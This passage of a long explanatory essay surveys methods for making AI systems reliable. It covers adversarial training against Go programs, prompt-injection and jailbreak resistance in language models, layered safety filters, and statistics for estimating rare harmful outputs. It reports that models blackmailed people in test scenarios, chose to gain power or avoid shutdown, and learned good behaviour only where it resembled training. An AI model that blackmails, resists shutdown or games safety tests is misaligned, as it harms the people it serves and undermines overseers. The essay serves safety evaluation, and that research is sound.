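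The team also suggested changing the task by counting only vividly described injuries and training the story generator itself instead of a separate filter. In the original task, a classifier could fail because it didn't understand a sentence, which is a benign failure. Describing an injury vividly takes some skill, so a model that can do it should also be able to learn not to. The revised task would therefore be a better model of malign failures, though it would be less relevant to failures such as a car misreading a sign.

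One reader of the original announcement raised the more basic objection that doubling the attacker's effort falls far short of high reliability. The reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Starting from 26 minutes, about twelve more doublings would bring the time a contractor with the tool needs to find one failure to a working year, and the reader suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. The team replied that 4,900 rewrites were not many for a model of this size and that larger models should learn more from each example.

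The team agreed that the experiment hadn't shown that adversarial training fails, since poor choices in training could explain the results. That defence of the method is reasonable, but it makes the experiment inconclusive. Even so, under Christiano's rule of N clean games, this system would never have been released, because the contractors were still winning about twice an hour.

### Nine rounds against a Go program

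Redwood's classifier may have failed because it was small, but that can't explain the failures of the best Go programs, which play far better than any human. Go also avoids two of the difficulties in Christiano's model. The rules determine who won, so the judge never makes a mistake, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against the programs' best-known weakness, so a policy without that weakness clearly exists. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this weakness from KataGo, the strongest open-source program.

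Earlier researchers had found the weakness by training an attacker to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, well under 1%, from positions with such rings. New versions defended well against the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker further, it won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version by using a larger ring. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

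Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once KataGo's results stopped improving, the attacker trained against the new version. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, but the attacker could usually win again after further training of its own.

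The final program's performance depended on how much it searched, which Tseng and colleagues measure in "visits" to possible positions before each move. The last attacker still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 visits. They also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computing power as the program's own training. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. So the nine rounds protected the program against some attackers but came nowhere near guaranteeing protection.

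Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences in size and position that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo seems to have learned each variation separately without learning the general idea. Changing the network design didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

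They still think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. This is one reason researchers are interested in methods that train on a model's internal activations and don't need a complete attack.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran a similar contest in robotics, with software agents revising attacks and defences for a humanoid robot. At one point the defender blocked sensor readings that showed a suspiciously large tilt. The attacker still made the robot fall, because its false readings grew gradually and the early ones looked normal. Under attack, the robot reached its goal in 10 of 40 runs (25%) without a defence and in 25 of 120 (21%) with one. The defences rescued some runs but evidently made others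 fail.

### Safeguards on recent language models

Developers of recent language models report much larger improvements than Redwood's. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The training attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker OpenAI had trained to produce them. Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to one difficult class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

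Some attacks still succeeded after training. In an exercise based on scenarios outside the training data, GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. On other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between a little over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection that human testers had written for a 2025 competition, but those attacks were not adapted to the new model.

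Other changes may explain part of the improvement. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several versions apart, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a trick. But OpenAI's smaller experiments suggest that the attacks helped, because models trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could test and revise attacks on GPT-5.6 during the exercise, but the Go results suggest that a new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better.

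*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model and an attacker together, then tested the finished model with several attack methods that adapt to their target. Success rates ranged from 9% to 24% across the methods, and the model did better than the alternatives in the same comparison. The defence focused mainly on attacks written in readable language, and about one in ten of those still worked. The highest success rate came from a method outside that focus.

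The effort an attacker needs has also risen. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which is more than five doublings, compared with one in Redwood's work. The testers still broke every system they tried.

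Davies, who works at the institute, credits the improvement to the companies' investment in safeguards, and found only a weak link between a model's capabilities and its resistance to jailbreaks. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes, as one would expect if protection depends on where companies put their effort. These times measure a company's safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

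### Training against covert misbehaviour

Training a model not to act against the people it works for is harder than training it to refuse harmful requests, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the training. Anthropic tests for this with scenarios in which a model can achieve its goal through blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in some scenarios. Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the test.

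The measured rate did reach zero in this case, but the underlying problem may remain. Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to the ones in the test. The model improved on the test but not on separate automated audits that Anthropic had kept out of the training. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

Training that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better. CalcSnippets (2026), citing Anthropic's post, reports that one intervention reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but rewriting the training responses to include reasoning about values and ethics reduced it to 3%. In another experiment, training on a large set of documents based on Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to Anthropic, such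 documents, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably, also improve behaviour in situations very different from those in training.

These results are more reassuring than the perfect scores, even though the rates are higher, because the training documents looked nothing like the test. A perfect score could mean that the model became safer, but it could also mean that the training data resembled the test or that the model recognized the test.

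### Layered defences

Since no single safeguard stops everything, developers combine several. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how much each layer added, using a random sample of prompts from Anthropic's own red-teaming:

| Safeguards in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a filter on inputs | 2% |
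| Safety training and filters on inputs and outputs | 0.5% |

Most of the protection came from the filters. The test used a fixed set of prompts, so attackers who adapted to the filters would probably succeed more often.

Filters also have to avoid refusing ordinary queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that refuses 0.05% of queries in normal use, down from 0.38% for the earlier system. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Attacks that work on only some of the questions could still exist.

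How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, both filters miss only 0.01% of attacks. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 1% still get through and the second filter adds nothing. For cases in between, let p be the share that each filter misses and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

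p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which sounds small, lets through eleven times as many attacks as independent filters would.

Anthropic's figures suggest, but don't establish, that the two filters miss some of the same attacks. The input filter let through about one in seven of the attacks that worked on the safety-trained model. If the output filter were equally good and its misses were independent of the input filter's, about 0.3% of attacks would have succeeded. The actual rate was 0.5%, which could be due to overlapping misses or to a weaker output filter.

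Misses tend to coincide when they have a common cause. If a car's two vision systems learned from footage of dry streets, both may fail to see a child in falling snow. A third system trained on the same footage would probably fail too, whereas a radar sensor might not. Two chatbot filters can share a weakness if they start from the same language model or learn from the same red team's attacks. Attackers can also search for inputs that get past every layer.

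In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine this problem for AI alignment techniques. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. They then consider seven real techniques and seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

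The cheapest and most established techniques are training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them adds less protection than one might hope. A better pair would be debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations. According to Dung and Mai, the only weakness both clearly have is that a model might generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness, which resembles what Anthropic saw when its model improved on the test but not on the audits.

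Dung and Mai present these judgements as exploratory, and some are questionable. They write that iterated amplification, the method Christiano hoped would produce a stronger judge, may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks it as prone to neither. Two techniques that share a weakness may also fail in different cases. And Dung and Mai leave monitoring and adversarial testing out of their analysis, though they consider both promising as additional layers because these methods work so differently from the seven techniques.

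Developers can measure more directly how much the filters' failures overlap by running every filter on the same attacks, including those another filter has already blocked, and counting the attacks that get past all of them. This requires many attacks when the filters are good. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks independently, developers need to run about 10,000 attacks to expect even one to get past both.

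## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Developers can measure a failure rate by counting failures only if they observe enough of them. The fleet of self-driving cars needed a failure rate below about 3 in 100 billion trips to keep its yearly chance of a catastrophe under 1%, and no programme of test drives would produce enough failures to measure a rate that low. Developers can still put an upper limit on the rate, and they have several ways to estimate it without waiting for failures to occur by chance.

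### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a car makes n test trips without a catastrophe. If its failure rate is ε and the trips are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of ε at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is very nearly −ε, which gives

ε ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trips the limit is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 catastrophes in a million trips. The car may be far safer than that, but 1,000 trips can't show it. For the fleet that makes a million trips a day, the rule gives:

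| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trips needed | Time the fleet needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 10 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8 years |
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100 billion | 274 years |

The 95% confidence level means that if a car's true failure rate is above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests will come out clean. The chance that this particular car's rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad cars the developer tends to build.

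A developer can easily misuse the rule by testing again after each fix. Suppose every new version of the software has a failure rate of 0.3%, and the developer gives each one a 1,000-trip test until a version passes. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of the first fourteen passes is just over 50%, even though none is safer than the first. Trips without a failure by an earlier version also don't count towards the limit for a later one. If a test contains one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

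The rule also assumes that the trips are independent, that they come from the same distribution as trips in deployment, and that the car behaves the same way after the test as during it. A thousand trips down one street on one afternoon provide much less evidence about the failure rate than a thousand independent trials.

The limit also depends on how reliably the judge detects failures. If the judge misses a share m of them at random, the limit becomes 3/((1 − m)n). The automatic judge that FAR.AI used to compare chatbots missed 23.6% of harmful replies, which would raise the limit from 3/n to 3.9/n. This correction is small, but it doesn't work for kinds of failure that the judge never detects. If no analyst can spot a subtle back door in a software update, even a million reviews that find nothing can't be used to set a limit on how often updates contain one.

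### Importance sampling

Testers get more failures if they concentrate on dangerous situations, but then the share of tests that fail is much higher than the failure rate in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in deployment, q(x) its probability in the test, and c(x) = 1 if the car fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n tests is

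ε̂ = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A situation that comes up a thousand times more often in the test than on the road counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average, because

Σ q(x) · c(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) c(x) = ε,

provided that q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the car could fail in deployment.

Suppose low sun and faded lane markings coincide on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes on 10% of those trips and on no others. Its failure rate is then one in a million. The developer doesn't know the failure rate but knows how rare the conditions are, and stages them in half of 1,000 test trips. About 50 tests end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the conditions' real frequency divided by their frequency in the tests, which is 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate.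 The developer would need more than 50 million random trips to get the same precision.

Now suppose the car also crashes whenever wet snow covers a speed limit sign, which happens on two trips in a million, so the true failure rate is three in a million. The developer hasn't thought of snow, so it can appear only in the ordinary half of the tests. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 tests, no test includes a snow-covered sign, and the estimate stays near one in a million. In the other 0.1%, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The average over many runs is still correct, but nearly every individual estimate is about a third of the true rate.

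Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the squared relative error of an estimate into two parts:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of tests that fail, and χ² measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in deployment. When low sun is the only cause of crashes, r is 5% and χ² is zero, which gives the 14%. If snow also causes crashes, χ² is about 22,000 and the true standard error is about 2,100%. A developer calculating the error from the test results would still get 14% almost every time, because the snow crashes that would reveal the larger error are missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that stable-looking weights do not prove that a test covers all the important failures.

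In theory, the best test would contain only failures, in the same relative proportions as in deployment. A developer who could design that test would already know the failure rate, so practical methods use a proxy to guess which inputs cause failures.

### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

In 2018, a team at DeepMind used earlier versions of an agent as the proxy. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes tests on ten agents. Five each drove a car around simulated race tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other five each kept a simulated human body standing and failed if it fell over.

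The team wanted a network that could predict the chance of failure from a starting condition, meaning the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Even a test as long as the whole training run would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. But the agents had failed much more often earlier in training, so the team trained the predictor on its existing records from that period.

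To search for a failure, the team drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, it sampled starting conditions with higher predicted risk more often, then used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the best method in theory is to multiply each starting condition's ordinary sampling frequency by a factor proportional to the square root of its failure probability. If one track is 100 times as likely to cause a failure as another, its factor should be 10 times as large.

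| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over the five agents. The team required the estimates to have a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate. Estimating the rate benefits much less than searching does, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate.

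The time savings were smaller too, because the predictor needs training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which is 61 times faster in total.

The team also tried a simpler approach, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often found a fall about ten times faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had apparently learned to handle those poses while remaining vulnerable to others, much as KataGo learned to defend against individual attacks but not the whole class.

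A good estimate can also help a developer decide which version to release. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. With the predictor-guided test, the team identified a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among those 36. The last version wasn't the most reliable, which makes sense if failures had become too rare for training to keep reducing them.

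This method is unreliable if the finished agent fails in ways that its weaker versions did not. Suppose an early version of a self-driving car hits walls on sharp bends. A predictor trained on those crashes will send testers to sharp bends. If the finished car handles bends well but has learned to speed where it detects no cameras, nothing in the training data would lead the predictor to flag empty straight roads. The estimate will then usually be too low, for the same reason as in the snow example. As a partial safeguard, the humanoid predictor assigned higher risks to poses unlike any in its training data. The team also suggested running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random results if they included several failures, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

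The method also needs a known distribution of starting conditions. The simulators provided one, and they detected crashes and falls without error. A developer of real cars would have to estimate how often each road condition occurs, and any errors in those estimates would make the weights wrong too.

### Asking a language model the same question 10,000 times

A language model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without jailbreaks. They took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

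| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when they give one answer per request, but not when they give 10,000. Both are small, downloadable models, so their failure rates don't apply to the leading commercial systems.

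A program judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare errors by the judge could greatly inflate the figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. If all of its 17.9% were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged about one answer in 50,000. But the judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers, so some of the 74% could still be false alarms.

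### Sampling from an unsafe version

Sampling ten thousand answers to every request is too much for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore made an unsafe version of each model, sampled answers from it, and used importance weights to estimate the original model's rate. Here x is a whole answer, and its weight is the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000.

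To make a model unsafe, the team took the difference between its average internal activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. This difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction from the activations as the model writes makes it refuse less, without retraining.

Removing too much makes the estimates worse. The unsafe version then writes answers that the original would hardly ever give, and may rarely write the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give. The team used two methods to keep the versions close. One blends the two models' probabilities at every word, and the other has the unsafe version write only the first few words and the original write the rest. The team chose the strength of the steering, the blend and the point at which to switch by searching on 10% of the requests.

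The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The method also worked for less severe failures, estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless questions. It helped most where these failures were rarest.

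The method measures how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so its estimates depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model with a true failure rate of one in a million will appear to fail about a hundred times as often as it does. If the judge misses some kinds of harm, the estimate omits them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models seldom have. The team tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

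### Rewording the question

Each estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites were meant to ask the same thing in different words, not to get past safeguards. Even small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite.

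Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, so the team checked 100 of the requests directly by sampling 100 ordinary answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewrites. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%.

A very low rate on one wording is therefore poor evidence about what will happen when millions of people ask the same thing in their own words. Developers need estimates for many wordings, from which they can calculate the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above a threshold τ. That chance is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ, where F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ. The team estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and predicted the worst risks in the other 70% quite accurately. This was a fairly easy test, because a random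 split puts rewrites of the same request on both sides. Predicting the worst case for a new topic would be harder.

### How far to trust the unsafe version

The published comparisons cover only moderately rare failures. Yang and colleagues note that the lowest nonzero failure rate the steering method has been checked against is one in 10,000. An estimate of one in 8 million may be right, but nobody has sampled enough ordinary answers to check it.

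An independent test was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples for each estimate. In three categories of harm, the average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, with the largest error for the rarest harm, which had a rate of 0.25%. But in two of the three categories, the unsafe version they used as a proxy gave harmful answers less often than the original model did, and in one of those only about half as often. Such a proxy can't reduce the number of samples needed, so the poor results may come from a badly chosen setting rather than from the method itself. They do show that testers can't assume a given proxy will work.

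Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal activations and later the judge's score. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, so it makes many copies of the answers in a small group that seems to be heading towards harm. These copies share the group's original weight, which keeps the final estimate correct on average. The errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%.

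This approach has a clear advantage over the steering method if people later change their minds about what counts as harmful. In an experiment with a small story-writing model, the researchers lowered the judge's threshold for toxic stories after collecting the samples. By the new definition, 2.9 stories in 10,000 were toxic. Reusing the steering method's samples gave an estimate 58% too low, because its unsafe version had concentrated on stories that were toxic by the old definition. Most versions of the new method gave estimates within about 2% of the actual rate.

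Yang and colleagues also use an unsafe version of the model, but they produce it by training the model's weights. They don't need examples of the failure to start with, only a signal that tends to increase along with it. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a developer could train a copy to issue delete commands more often and count only the cases where the whole sequence occurs. The signal can include many harmless cases, which only waste samples, but it must cover every important route to the failure because training would steer the copy away from any route it left out.

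They tested this down to rates of one in a billion. Checking such rates by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion answers for 10% precision, so they chose an event whose true rate they could calculate from the model's own word probabilities: whether a given word fragment appears in a short text. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the smaller of two models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. But a word fragment is much easier to define than a catastrophe, and the training signal targeted it directly.

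Another method needs no proxy model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts with one answer and repeatedly proposes edits to it, accepting or rejecting each edit by a rule that makes unusual answers more common by a known amount. This works best if small edits lead gradually towards the failure. Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, and it never produced one.

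### Forecasting from a small test

All these methods estimate the risk from queries or situations the testers can already sample. A deployed chatbot will receive far more queries than any test includes, and the worst of them will probably be worse than anything in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much worse they will be.

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that the model produces a given behaviour when it samples an answer to that query. A test that samples one answer per query would usually record no failure, whether the elicitation probability is 3% or 0.001%. Measuring these probabilities shows that the 3% query is a near miss, and also how quickly the probabilities rise among the highest-ranked queries.

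Because probabilities can't exceed 1, extending a straight line through them could give impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score by taking logarithms twice:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, a probability of 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 90% has 2.3. Any score, however high, converts back into a probability below 1.

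They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ falls exponentially at the top end, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

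Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b,

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

In the paper, the last line has ln n − b instead of ln n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line before. The appendix confirms the plus sign. It gives a = −1/β and b = μ/β for a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, and with these values the corrected formula gives Q(n) = μ + β ln n, as it should.

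To make a forecast, developers follow these steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every query in the test and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score goes with 1/1,000 and the tenth highest with 10/1,000.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points to find a and b.
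4. Calculate Q(n) for the planned number of queries and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a = −4 and b = −12. The forecasts are then:

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

In this example, the worst of the 1,000 test queries would fail about once in 36 attempts, but a deployment with a million queries would probably include one that fails about half the time. The printed formula would give the worst test query a 99% failure rate, which contradicts the data used for the fit. The forecasts can't have used that formula, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

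### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checked them against the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for the bell curve. They improved with more test queries. In one comparison, with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer across a deployment, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average (1.3 orders of magnitude).

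The straight-line forecasts underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would do so about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate risk. This is the safer error, because an underestimate may lead a company to release a dangerous system, while an overestimate usually wastes only time and money. Still, a developer who relied on a single forecast would underestimate the risk about a third of the time.

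*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to score estimates that lets the tester decide, based on what is at stake, how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper uses this score to compare several methods, including some that use a network's internal activations. A method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted as much worse, while a less biased method usually did better when the two errors counted about equally. The score also stays finite when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero, which happens when a search finds no failing input. Earlier scores broke down in that case, even though a false zero is perhaps the most dangerous estimate a method can give.

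Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, because this can be calculated without sampling any answers. The measured risks were too low, since other sentences with the same content didn't count. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. Checking for a key term produces errors in both directions, since a harmless answer can contain the term and a harmful one can lack it. Importance sampling could supply better elicitation probabilities with a manageable amount of computation, and Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

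The approach also worked on a less obviously adversarial problem. The team wrote about 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling a model to act as a legal or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for forecasts using the bell curve. Multiple-choice answers may not reveal much about what a model would do when it can act.

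A forecast fails if the queries in deployment come from a different distribution than those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume the distributions are the same, which is reasonable for a company that tests on a random sample of last month's traffic and expects next month's to be similar. It is a poor assumption for queries from attackers, who change them once they learn what works. The forecast also requires the ten highest scores to be typical of the extreme end. If one query in 10 million uses a trick that appears nowhere in a test of 1,000, the line through the top ten does not reflect it. The team checked its forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends the line over six.

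Developers can shorten that distance by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast of how long a deployment can continue at low risk. This would detect a gradual change in what users ask, but would give no warning if the first query of a new kind caused a catastrophe.

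## Methods that do not need a concrete failing input

Some failures are real but almost impossible to produce on purpose. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any file into 256 bits that look random. If one particular hash counts as a failure, nobody can feasibly find an input that causes it. A red team would find no failures, and importance sampling would have none to reweight. But the hash behaves like 256 coin tosses, so the failure rate is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

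That rate is too low to matter, but the same kind of reasoning might reveal a rate that is high enough to matter. Researchers have tried to replace the failing input with a description of it, a calculation of its probability, or a proof that no such input exists.

### Describing an input instead of building it

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a failing input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the idea in detail and calls such a description a pseudo-input. For the car that speeds where it detects no cameras, the adversary might submit "a street where the car is certain that nobody is recording it", without having to simulate the street well enough to convince the car. An overseer judges how likely the car is to behave unacceptably there, and training penalises the car accordingly.

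Hubinger uses Christiano's two conditions for a notion of "acceptable" behaviour. People should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting both count as acceptable. The method therefore mainly defends against malign failures and would do little about honest mistakes such as misreading a sign.

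Christiano also set two conditions for the descriptions. A model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty, and if a bad model fails on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one. These conditions can conflict. If the adversary could submit "inputs that make the car want to kill people", no car could pass, because the description already includes the failure. Christiano's version therefore excludes this description but allows ones such as "an input that contains X".

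Hubinger drops this restriction and weights each description α by how often it will apply in deployment:

penalty = P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

Suppose one trip in 1,000 is on a street that fits the description, and the overseer thinks the car would speed dangerously on 1% of those trips. The penalty is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or about ten dangerous trips a day for a fleet that makes a million trips a day. A good car now gets almost no penalty for the description "inputs that make the car want to kill people", because P(α) is close to zero.

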